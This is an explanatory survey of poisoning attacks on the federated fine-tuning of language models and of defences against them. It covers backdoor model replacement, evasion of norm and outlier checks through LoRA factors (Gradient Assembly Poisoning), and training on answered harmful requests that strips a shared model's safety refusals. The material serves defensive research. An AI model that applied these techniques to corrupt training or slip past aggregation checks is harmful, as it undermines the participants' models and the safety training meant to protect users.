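# Attacks and defences in the federated training of large language models, and the benchmarks that test them

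## How language models are fine-tuned across many parties, and who could attack the process

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters to a server. The server combines the changes into a new shared model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. Researchers and some institutions now apply it to large language models. The clients usually begin with a model that someone else has already trained on public text and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on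 their own specialised text.

Federated training keeps each client's data with that client, but it has two weaknesses. Only the client can inspect its own data, so it can train on harmful examples or send a false model update, and the damage reaches everyone's model. The updates also contain information about the text used to produce them, so whoever receives them may be able to recover that text.

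### One round of training

*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for language models. The server loads a pre-trained model, chooses which parameters the clients may train, and freezes the rest. It sends the model to the clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns an update, which is either the change in the trainable parameters or a gradient. The server aggregates the updates (merges them into one) and sends out the result. One such cycle is called a round.

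The standard aggregation rule, FedAvg (federated averaging), takes a weighted mean. Let nₖ be the number of training examples on client k, n the total over the clients in the round, and vₖ client k's model after local training. The next shared model is

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) vₖ

A client with 9,000 examples counts nine times as much in the average as a client with 1,000. Because every client started from the same model wₜ, the server gets the same new model whether it averages the clients' models vₖ or averages their updates vₖ − wₜ and adds the result to wₜ.

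In FedSGD, a simpler version of FedAvg, each client computes a single gradient gₖ, the direction in which its prediction error rises fastest, and the server takes one step the opposite way: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ, where η sets the step size. A FedAvg client takes many such steps before it sends anything. With E passes over its data in batches of B examples, it takes E·nₖ/B steps, so a client with 5,000 examples, batches of 50 and two passes takes 200 steps per round. If each client makes one pass and treats its whole dataset as one batch, the two methods are the same. McMahan and colleagues added the local steps because phones have slow connections, and they found that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

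Averaging the parameters of neural networks can easily produce a useless model. In one test, McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters. When both networks had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In federated fine-tuning, the parties always start from the same parameters.

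The number of local steps also affects privacy attacks on clients. Deng and colleagues designed their attack for FedSGD, where the server receives the gradient of one batch. The attack tests whether a given text was in a client's training data. After 200 local steps, an update combines the effects of many batches, most of them computed at parameter values the server never saw, so a success rate measured in one setting may not hold in the other.

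Several common variants each change one part of FedAvg:

- FedProx, from Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, adds a penalty (μ/2)‖v − wₜ‖² to each client's training objective, which holds the local model v near the shared one, and accepts unfinished work from slow clients.
- FedOPT, from Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, treats the average update as if it were a gradient and lets the server apply its own optimiser to it, for instance Adam.
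- FedNOVA, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, divides each update by the number of local steps behind it before averaging.

FedNOVA addresses a problem in FedAvg that an attacker could exploit. Wang and colleagues proved for a simple quadratic model that FedAvg drifts towards the clients that take more steps. Suppose that two clients have equal amounts of data, that their losses are lowest when a parameter is 0 and 1 respectively, and that they take 10 and 90 steps per round. With a small step size, FedAvg settles at 0.9, although the fair compromise is 0.5. A client can therefore gain influence by training longer, or by overstating the size of its dataset, nₖ, if the server does not check it.

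### LoRA, and what goes wrong when the server averages it

Sending billions of parameters back and forth in every round is slow, so most research on federated fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (2021) freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted matrix is W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. In the federated version described in *FISGuard* (2026), clients train and send only A and B.

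Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, shows the saving. It has 32 layers, and the matrices people usually adapt are 4,096 by 4,096. At rank 32, B and A each hold 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers, so each adapted matrix needs 262,144. Adapting two matrices per layer gives 16,777,216 trainable numbers, about 0.25% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion. At two bytes per number, a client sends about 34 megabytes instead of about 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

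The shortcut creates a problem when the server averages the clients' updates. The product BA determines how the model changes, but the simplest servers average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiply the averages. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one client sends (b, a) = (1, 1) while the other sends (−1, −1). Each client's product is 1, so the correct average is 1. But the b's average to 0 and so do the a's, so the server gets 0 and leaves the model unchanged, even though both clients' updates would have changed it in the same way.

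*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) writes out the general case. For two clients, separate averaging gives

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

where the correct result is ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The unwanted terms pair one client's B with another client's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these pairs "chimeric", since no client ever trained those two matrices together, and blames them for the fragility of the method when clients have different data. A little algebra supports this. With m equally weighted clients, the correct average minus the separate one equals (1/m) Σᵢ (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā), where the bars mark averages. The error disappears if all clients share the same A or the same B, and it tends to grow as they move apart. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), it also compounds from round to round.

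The server could multiply first and average the products, but the result generally has a higher rank than r, so it cannot be split back into a thin A and B for the next round. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) instead keeps the separately averaged matrices for further training and adds the leftover error to the frozen weights. In the example with single numbers, the missing 1 would go into W₀. This makes the aggregation exact, but every client has to apply the correction to its frozen weights.

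Averaging A and B separately also creates a security problem, because a server that checks each one on its own never checks their product. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this gap.

### Clients whose data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. If a server shuffled a dataset and divided it among its clients, each client's data would be IID, and a model's error on one client's data would on average match its error on all the data. McMahan and colleagues use "non-IID" for every other case, including those where one client's data are arbitrarily unrepresentative of the whole. Real federations are nearly always non-IID. For example, notes from a cancer hospital differ from those from a children's hospital, and the typing history on one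 phone doesn't represent the whole population's.

Researchers with only one public dataset must create such differences between clients artificially, usually with the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. For each category of example, the experimenter draws a set of shares and splits the category among the clients accordingly. A parameter, usually written α, controls how uneven the split is. With ten clients, each client's expected share of a category is 10 per cent whatever α is. At α = 100, the standard deviation of that share is about 1 percentage point, so all clients look alike. At α = 0.1, it is about 21 points, so one or two clients typically hold most of a category and the others have almost none.

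The method needs categories to split the data by. Image datasets come with labels, but free text often does not, so the experimenter has to choose a category, such as topic or type of task. The clients then differ in that one respect but may still resemble each other in style, language and quality. Splits along institutional lines are more realistic. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave each of four computing centres its own groups of chemistry tasks, for example reaction chemistry at one and property prediction at another.

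Non-IID data make training harder. In experiments by Li and colleagues, which predate large language models, FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in highly varied settings. Non-IID data also complicate defence, because an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update, which the server may mistake for an attack.

### Deployments and research in 2025 and 2026

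The clearest production use of federated training for large language models is at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced a working prototype in December 2025. By September 2026, according to Kotevska and colleagues, the laboratories had moved the workflow to classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three sites.

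*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a deployment that mostly uses continued pre-training, which means further training on plain documents, for Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The trial runs used FedAvg for eight rounds on about two billion tokens (word fragments) of public scientific papers, which the team split three ways. Sandia's first set of real laboratory data contained about 150 million tokens. The sites exchange the model's weights. Much of the attack research instead assumes LoRA and instruction-response pairs, so its numbers apply here only indirectly. Carlson says barriers to widespread adoption at the laboratories remain.

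Other work with large language models is still research. The chemistry experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on more than 1,700 graphics processors across four US supercomputers. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it beat every model trained at a single centre. However, the data were public and the team had reserved the machines. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), a benchmark by the company Sherpa.ai on its own platform, also found that federated fine-tuning beat training at one institution, and that it came close to training on pooled data. Sherpa.ai has a commercial interest in that result.

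Business federations also exist outside language modelling. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes networks run by the company Apheris. In one, nine large drug companies train models of molecular structure together. Another connects several hospitals with data on more than 50,000 patients. These networks show that such federations tend to be small, but they are not evidence about language models.

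Phone keyboards, by contrast, involve huge numbers of clients and tiny models. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that all production language models in Google's Gboard keyboard that learn from user data do so through federated learning with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user can affect the result. These models do tasks such as predicting the next word. Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, but Google fine-tunes it on synthetic text because training a model that size on phones strains their computing power and bandwidth. The small federated models help select the synthetic examples that most resemble real typing.

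### Who could attack, and from where

In *FedSecurity*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) divide attackers into active ones, who tamper with data or models, and passive ones, who only try to infer private information. What attackers can do in practice depends on their position in the system.

| Position | What it sees | What it can change | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own data and each round's shared model | Its training examples (data poisoning) or the update it sends (model poisoning) | Corrupt the model |
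| Curious client | The same | Nothing beyond its ordinary contribution | Learn about other clients' data |
| Honest-but-curious server | Each client's update, unless cryptography hides it, and every shared model | Nothing, as it follows the protocol | Learn about clients' data |
| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out and the way it combines updates | Either |
| Outsider on the network | Updates and models in transit, if they travel unencrypted | The same traffic, if nothing verifies it | Either |
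| Outsider who publishes text that clients collect | Nothing of the training | Part of a client's data | Corrupt the model |
| Outsider who uses the finished model | The model's answers | Nothing | Learn about clients' data |

An attacker can corrupt the model by stopping it from learning altogether or by planting a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a particular feature. Attacks that extract information about the data range from confirming that a known document was in the training set to recovering text word for word. Han and colleagues also consider a "sybil" with access to every dataset and every model. No participant in the deployments above has that much access, so results that assume it describe a worst case.

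The outsider on the network is the easiest of these attackers to stop. The three US laboratories, for example, send their weights through encrypted tunnels. The finished model is harder to protect. Sandia Lab News lists keeping it from memorising or reproducing the laboratories' data as a task for further research. Kotevska and colleagues say more generally that nobody has yet validated, at this scale, a way to measure how much information shared weights leak under realistic conditions.

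The number of clients greatly affects the threat. Reddi and colleagues distinguish federations of large institutions, where most clients take part in every round, from federations of devices, where only a small fraction does. In a federation of three with equal weights, one malicious member supplies a third of every aggregate, and defences that look for outliers have only two other updates to compare with that member's. Privacy is also weaker. With only two clients, each can calculate the other's update exactly by subtracting its own contribution from the average, and in a group of three, two members who collude can do the same to the third. But the members know one another and have signed agreements, so the more likely danger is a dishonest employee or an intruder at one site, or a member that is curious about its partners.

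Almost all of this is reversed when the devices are phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's older system trained a Japanese keyboard model with 6,500 devices per round, and that 8.5 million devices contributed over 38 days. With equal weights, one phone supplies about 0.015 per cent of a round's aggregate, and in a comparable English run no phone could take part in more than 8 of 5,000 rounds. If the server picks evenly among the 8.5 million devices, an attacker would need about 85,000 of them to hold 1 per cent of the average round. A single device can make up for its small weight by sending an enormous update, unless the server caps the size. Google also cannot vet the owners of millions of phones the way three laboratories can vet each other.

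In Google's newer system, phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data, which only publicly logged programs can decrypt, inside secure hardware on the server. This would hardly count as federated learning under the 2016 description, in which the data never leave the phone, but Google has since redefined the term around privacy principles. A malicious phone can still supply bad examples, but it can no longer send an arbitrary update, and the server's operator has no individual updates to study. Privacy now depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security limitations. They have so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, several hundred times smaller than Llama-2-7B.

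## Attacks that alter the updates clients send

In FedAvg, the server cannot tell whether an update came from honest training. A malicious client can skip training and send arbitrary numbers, or train as usual and change the result before sending it. Both are called model poisoning. In a Byzantine attack, the update may be completely arbitrary, and the aim is usually to stop the shared model from learning. The first such attacks were easy to spot, but later attackers built updates that resemble honest ones, and LoRA gives them a new way to do so.

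### Zeros, noise, reversed signs and oversized updates

In a zero attack, the client sends only zeros. The damage depends on whether clients are supposed to send changes to the model or whole models. If one of ten equally weighted clients sends zeros in place of changes, the average change is only about a tenth smaller. Zeros in place of a whole model pull every weight in the shared model a tenth of the way towards zero, which can quickly ruin a pre-trained model.

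In a random attack, the client sends noise. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) uses a version that draws each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. In the Llama-2-7B example above, which has 16,777,216 trainable parameters, such an update would have a length (the square root of the sum of squares) of about 2,048. Honest fine-tuning usually changes each parameter by far less than 0.5, so a simple limit on length would catch the attack.

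Sign flipping is harder to catch by checking the size of updates. The client trains honestly, then reverses the sign of every number in its update, which changes the direction but not the size. Suppose ten clients would all have sent roughly the same update u, but two flip it. The average is (8u − 2u)/10 = 0.6u, so learning slows but continues. To reverse the average, the two would have to send updates more than four times the normal size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, note that adding noise and flipping signs require no knowledge of other clients, and that both attacks are handled well by aggregation rules such as Krum and the median, which favour updates near the middle of the group.

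Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a different purpose. The attacker has already trained a model X, typically one with a backdoor, and wants the server to adopt it. Averaging normally dilutes one client's contribution, so the attacker multiplies the update to compensate. With ten equally weighted clients and a current model w, the malicious client sends 10(X − w). If the other nine send updates uᵢ, the new shared model is

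w + (1/10) · 10(X − w) + (1/10) Σ uᵢ = X + (1/10) Σ uᵢ

Late in training, the honest updates are small or largely cancel out, so the server's model is close to X after a single round. The right multiplier is the number of participants divided by the server's learning rate. Clients usually know neither, but Zhang and colleagues say an attacker can estimate the multiplier by trial and error.

The attack's weakness is that it makes the malicious update ten times as long. If the server limits every update to a normal length, a step called norm clipping, the attacker again contributes only a tenth of the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also added a penalty during the attacker's training that keeps the malicious model close to an ordinary one. This makes the update look less unusual before scaling but does not hide the scaling.

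### Attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

The next generation of attackers hid malicious updates within the natural variation between honest ones. These attacks were first studied on small image classifiers, and the original results provide little evidence about language models.

In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the honest clients, then all report a value shifted from the mean by a modest number of standard deviations. Some honest clients' values lie further from the mean, so a server that discards extreme values may discard those and keep the attackers' values. Each shift is small, but the attackers apply it to every parameter in every round.

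In their test on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a fifth of the clients were malicious and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The model had about a million parameters and reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. Under attack it lost 66 per cent of that accuracy with Krum, 45 per cent with a trimmed mean, which drops outlying values before averaging, and 28 per cent with plain averaging. Plain averaging dilutes the shift across all clients, whereas Krum uses a single client's update in full and often selected a malicious one. But plain averaging offers no defence against model replacement, so it is not a safe substitute.

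The attackers estimated the mean and spread of the updates from the malicious clients' own data, without needing to see anyone else's update. This worked because every client's data came from the same distribution. With non-IID data, a few malicious clients would estimate the other clients' updates less accurately.

Inner product manipulation exploits a gap in what robust aggregation guarantees. The inner product of two updates is positive when they point broadly the same way. According to *Fall of Empires* (2019), existing defences limited how far the server's result could be from the honest average but did not ensure that the inner product of the two was positive. If the honest average is small, the result can be close to it and still point broadly the opposite way.

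An example with one parameter shows this. Three honest clients send −1, 1 and 3, which average 1, and two malicious clients each send −0.5. The mean of all five values is 0.4, so averaging moves the model in the right direction. But the median is −0.5, so a server that uses the median moves the model in the wrong direction. A limit on the size of updates would not exclude the malicious values, because they are smaller in magnitude than every honest value.

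In the general form, each of M malicious clients among K sends −ε times the honest average. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that plain averaging keeps the right direction as long as ε is below K/M − 1. For two attackers among ten clients, that limit is 4, the same as for sign flipping. The attackers must know the honest average, which a client normally does not see before it submits its update.

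In the MinMax attack, the attacker moves an update as far as possible from the honest average while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. To do this, the attacker needs the individual honest updates or a good estimate of them. In the mimic attack, the malicious clients copy one honest client's update. Each copy is a legitimate update, but together they give that client's data too much weight, so the attack depends on clients having different data.

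Researchers still test defences against these attacks. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (November 2026) uses A Little Is Enough, inner product manipulation and mimic. However, these attacks may be weak stand-ins for an attack on a language model. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran A Little Is Enough and random noise against three language models, with two malicious clients and five honest ones. Both attacks reduced the accuracy of DistilBERT (67 million parameters) but had much less effect on Qwen2.5 (500 million).

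The updates from A Little Is Enough also stood out because they were too close to the average. If each of d parameters varies by about σ, an honest update lies about σ√d from the mean. An update shifted from the mean by half a standard deviation in every parameter lies only half as far away. That can make Krum more likely to select it, but a server that also checks for updates unusually close to the mean would detect it.

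### The unchecked product in LoRA

The attacks described so far all treat an update as one long list of numbers. As mentioned earlier, LoRA adds another gap because a server that checks B and A separately never checks their product.

In another example with single numbers, one honest client sends (b, a) = (1, 0.1) and another sends (0.1, 1), so each product is 0.1. A third client sends (1, 1). Its b is no larger than the first client's and its a is no larger than the second's, but its product is 1, ten times that of either honest client. If the server averages the products, the shared change is 0.4 instead of 0.1. If it averages the factors separately, the shared change is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, instead of the 0.28 it would have been if the third client had sent either honest pair.

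The two honest clients in this example are making the same change to the model. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) gives the general rule that, for any invertible matrix Q, the pairs (B, A) and (BQ, Q⁻¹A) have the same product. The normal range for B or A therefore partly reflects how clients happen to split their updates between the two. Real clients start each round from the same factors, so their splits probably differ by less than the tenfold gap in this example, which exaggerates what an attacker would usually gain this way.

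With real matrices, though, an attacker can also lengthen the product BA without lengthening B or A. The length of BA is at most the length of B times the length of A. The product reaches that maximum when both factors concentrate their length in one matching direction, but only 1/√r of it when each spreads its length evenly over r independent directions. At rank 16, a client could therefore make its product four times as long by moving from an even spread to one matching direction. It could also reverse the sign of B alone, which would reverse the whole change without altering any of the lengths.

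### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

In January 2026, Dong and colleagues built Gradient Assembly Poisoning, an attack that exploits this flaw. The attacker prepares a LoRA pair that produces wrong answers to chosen inputs. Over many rounds, the malicious clients move the shared factors towards that pair, while keeping each factor within the range they expect of an honest client. They use the server's broadcasts to estimate how much honest factors vary. They do not see other clients' data and need not coordinate.

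In the experiments, ten clients, two of them malicious, took part in every round. They fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, GPT-2 and three sizes of LLaMA on a public collection of 15,000 instructions and responses, and the server averaged the factors with FedAvg. The table compares each model after clean training and after the attack. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

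| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Answers with malicious content, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.43% → 6.55% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.39% → 3.66% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.13% → 5.13% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.32% → 5.60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0.00% → 0.67% |

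These results contradict Dong and colleagues' headline claim that BLEU fell from 0.83 to 0.71 on LLaMA-13B, a drop of 14.5 per cent. In their results table, LLaMA-13B's score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 under attack, while the attacked 7B model scored 0.71, so they probably compared two different models by mistake. The largest fall in the table is 25 per cent, for ChatGLM.

The last column is better evidence, since malicious content became more common in all five models, though it remained a small share of the answers. The paper's most dramatic figure, an 833 per cent increase for LLaMA-7B on questions about geography and engineering, is a rise from 0.81 to 7.56 per cent of answers. Dong and colleagues also say the attack preserves surface fluency. About 92.6 per cent of answers still ran to ten words or more, but perplexity roughly doubled on LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-33B and more than tripled on ChatGLM.

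The attack was faster than poisoning the training data. On LLaMA-13B, it reached the target success rate in 42 rounds and 4.2 hours of GPU time, while data poisoning took 82 rounds and 6.8 hours.

Dong and colleagues then tried three detectors, and none of them was a hard test:

- Norm thresholding rejects factors that lie too far from the average. It caught no malicious clients, which is unsurprising because the attackers deliberately limit that distance.
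- FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates keep pointing the same way, a sign of collusion. It flagged 1.2 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of honest ones. The two attackers worked independently.
- Spectral Signatures, a method originally for finding poisoned examples in a training set, caught no attackers and had a false positive rate of 13.65 per cent.

None of the three examined the product. Dong and colleagues propose examining it but did not test this, so the experiments do not show how much of the attack's success depends on the flaw. Attacks that drifted slowly while staying within the range of honest updates also worked in 2019, on models without LoRA. Because the attacker produces the target pair by fairly ordinary fine-tuning, the pair's product may also have an ordinary length.

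### What it would cost to check the product

Dong and colleagues warn that checking the product would give up some of LoRA's efficiency. That is true if the server multiplies B and A out in full. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, this takes about 537 million multiplications and produces 16.8 million numbers. But the server can find the length of the product without calculating the product itself:

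‖BA‖² = ⟨BᵀB, AAᵀ⟩

Here BᵀB and AAᵀ are only 32 by 32, and the brackets mean that the server multiplies matching entries and adds the results. This takes about 8.4 million multiplications, 64 times fewer than multiplying out the matrix in full. The Llama-2-7B example has 64 adapted matrices, so checking a client's entire update takes about as many multiplications as multiplying out one matrix in full. An ordinary computer can do this in under a second.

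In *FedPA-LoRA*, Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) use an extended version of the formula to measure the distance between two products. They developed it to improve training, but a server could use it to compare each client's product with the shared one or with other clients'. They also timed three ways of doing a related task, combining six clients' updates to Llama 3-8B. Averaging the factors took 0.02 seconds per round. Building the full average product and compressing it again took 152 seconds, but a method that never builds the full matrix gave the same best approximation in 0.12 seconds.

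At least one defence already examines products. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the server reconstructs the full change in each client's product and uses it to set that client's weight. On a news-classification task with five honest clients and two malicious ones, the attackers' weights fell to nearly zero. The models had only 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include Gradient Assembly Poisoning.

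This defence checks each client's product but then averages B and A separately, which creates mismatched pairs that no individual check covers. In the example with single numbers, three honest clients with products of 0.1 gave a shared product of 0.28. The server should therefore also check the combined product. *FraQ* (2026) describes how to analyse it from a small matrix, again without building the full matrix.

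The FFA-LoRA method removes this problem by freezing A for every client. Clients send only B, so the server knows exactly what change each B will make, and averaging the B matrices gives the exact average of those changes. Jeon and colleagues caution that freezing A may slow training or limit what the model can learn. Any check on individual clients also requires the server to see their updates, which some privacy protections prevent.

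Checking the product of a client's factors would stop an attacker from hiding an unusual change behind ordinary-looking factors, but the change itself can also look ordinary. Cai and colleagues designed their attack to produce such changes. They define each client's update as its product BA and keep the malicious updates within limits on distance and similarity. On news classification, the attack reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent for DistilBERT, 26 per cent for the 160-million-parameter Pythia and 6 per cent for Qwen2.5. The malicious updates' distances and similarities closely overlapped with those of honest clients. The attacker in these experiments could observe some of the honest clients' updates before sending its own, which an ordinary client cannot do.

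## Poisoned training examples that weaken a model's safety training

A malicious client can also follow the training procedure exactly but use examples that teach the model something harmful. Against image classifiers, attackers usually do this by mislabelling pictures so that the model makes more mistakes. Developers also train language models to refuse some requests, which gives attackers another target.

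A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. Safety alignment is further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Later fine-tuning can undo this. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for restoring refusals, reports that earlier studies overrode them with very little data and found that even harmless specialised data can weaken them. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that companies that let customers fine-tune a model still tend to assume its refusals will survive.

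One client's training examples can weaken the shared model's refusals, even if the client doesn't intend it. *FedDetox* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose data include sessions debugging vulnerable code.

### Training on answered harmful requests

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested an attack of this kind with seven honest clients and three malicious ones. The honest clients trained on conversations between real users and chatbots from the public datasets LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. These pairs came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset whose answers people have labelled safe or unsafe, or from another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

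Each of the ten clients had 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, each client trained LoRA matrices for ten steps, and the server combined their updates with FedAvg. The model was the pre-trained version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had not trained to refuse as it had the chat version. The model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' conversations, so the experiment mostly measured whether attackers could prevent it from doing so.

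Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and scored its answers with three safety metrics. A fourth metric measured helpfulness.

- Rule is the percentage of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase.
- MD-Judge is the percentage that a language model trained as a safety classifier considers safe.
- RM is the score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Higher is better.
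- MT-1 is the score for the first turn of MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

Rule counts an apology followed by harmful instructions as safe, and a harmless reply without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. MD-Judge takes the request and the whole answer as input, so it is probably more reliable, though classifiers also make mistakes.

| Honest data | Malicious data | Rule | MD-Judge | RM | MT-1 |
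|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | None | 82.88 | 66.15 | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | −2.97 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 43.27 | 11.35 | −3.62 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | None | 79.04 | 43.27 | −1.63 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | −2.73 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 30.58 | 5.78 | −3.03 | 4.40 |

With LMSYS-Chat, the MD-Judge score fell from 66 to 26 or 11, while helpfulness barely changed. A server that tested the model only on ordinary questions would not have detected the attack. The WildChat model scored poorly on safety even without an attack, with MD-Judge classifying fewer than half of its answers as safe.

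The attack also worked in larger federations. With 30 per cent of clients malicious, the MD-Judge score fell from about 55 to 11 with 50 clients and to 9 with 100. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the same paper, added a test with one malicious client among ten, and the Rule score on WildChat still fell from 79 to 55.

### Why existing defences did little

Ye and colleagues replaced FedAvg with six defences in turn: the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual. All six work by comparing clients' updates with one another. The abstract reports a benefit of at most 4 per cent, but the tables show larger gains. The best defence against each of the four attacks raised the MD-Judge score by between 1.7 and 5.4 points. When the honest clients used WildChat and the attackers used generated data, DnC raised the Rule score from 30.58 to 45.58.

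In the conference version, DnC made a still larger gain with two malicious clients instead of three, raising the Rule score from 36 to 57. But with one malicious client, both DnC and Krum scored about 7 points lower than plain averaging. These swings suggest that chance had a large effect on the results, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs. No defence brought scores close to those achieved without an attack.

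The proposed explanation is that harmful and ordinary examples pull the model in similar directions, whereas mislabelled pictures pull an image classifier in the opposite direction from correctly labelled ones. If a classifier gives a picture probability p of showing a cat, the gradient of the error with respect to its cat score is p − 1, which is negative, when the label is "cat", and p, which is positive, when the label is "dog". A client with flipped labels therefore pushes against the honest clients. In a chatbot's training data, an honest example might pair a request for a recipe with a recipe, while a malicious one pairs a harmful request with instructions. Both make a direct, detailed answer more likely, so the malicious example conflicts only with the honest examples that contain refusals.

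Ye and colleagues gave each of five datasets, two of them malicious, to a pair of clients and compared the directions of the clients' updates. The malicious clients did not form a visible cluster, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero. However, they made the comparison in round 100, after a schedule had steadily reduced the size of the training steps, so differences may have been clearer earlier. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on newer models and were able to separate malicious updates from honest ones with a trained classifier.

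The sampling also put the defences at a disadvantage. When a server draws three clients at random from seven honest and three malicious ones, at least two of the three are malicious in about 18 per cent of rounds. A defence that trusts the majority cannot work in those rounds. This only partly explains the failures, because Krum and DnC also failed against a single malicious client, which is never in the majority.

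Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, removed this disadvantage by having all 15 clients take part in every round. They also started from four chat models that already refused most harmful requests, answering fewer than 4 per cent of them. When malicious clients took part in fine-tuning with LoRA, the models answered more than 70 per cent by round 20 in most cases, so the attack can also remove existing refusals.

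In one experiment, 15 clients, three of them malicious, trained Phi-3.5-Mini. The model initially answered 1.3 per cent of AdvBench requests harmfully. The table shows the percentage after 20 rounds with plain averaging and with two defences.

| Honest clients' data | Plain averaging | DnC | ClippedClustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 49.5 | 85.5 | 3.0 |
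| Half the clients with each | 77.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

Both defences stopped the attack when all the honest clients had medical questions, but failed when half had medical questions and half had mathematics questions. This fits the idea that ordinary differences between honest clients can hide a malicious one, but it does not explain why DnC also failed when all the honest clients had mathematics questions.

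### Repairing the combined model

Ye and colleagues propose that the server repair the model after training instead of looking for malicious clients. The server fine-tunes the combined model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model stays helpful. The examples can come from an existing dataset, an outside language model, or the damaged model. To generate refusals, the server adds a warning that the request is unsafe and asks for a safe reply.

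The table gives MD-Judge scores, with MT-1 in brackets.

| Honest and malicious data | Attacked model | Existing dataset | Outside model | Damaged model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 25.96 (4.14) | 44.23 (4.11) | 84.23 (4.23) | 72.88 (3.73) |
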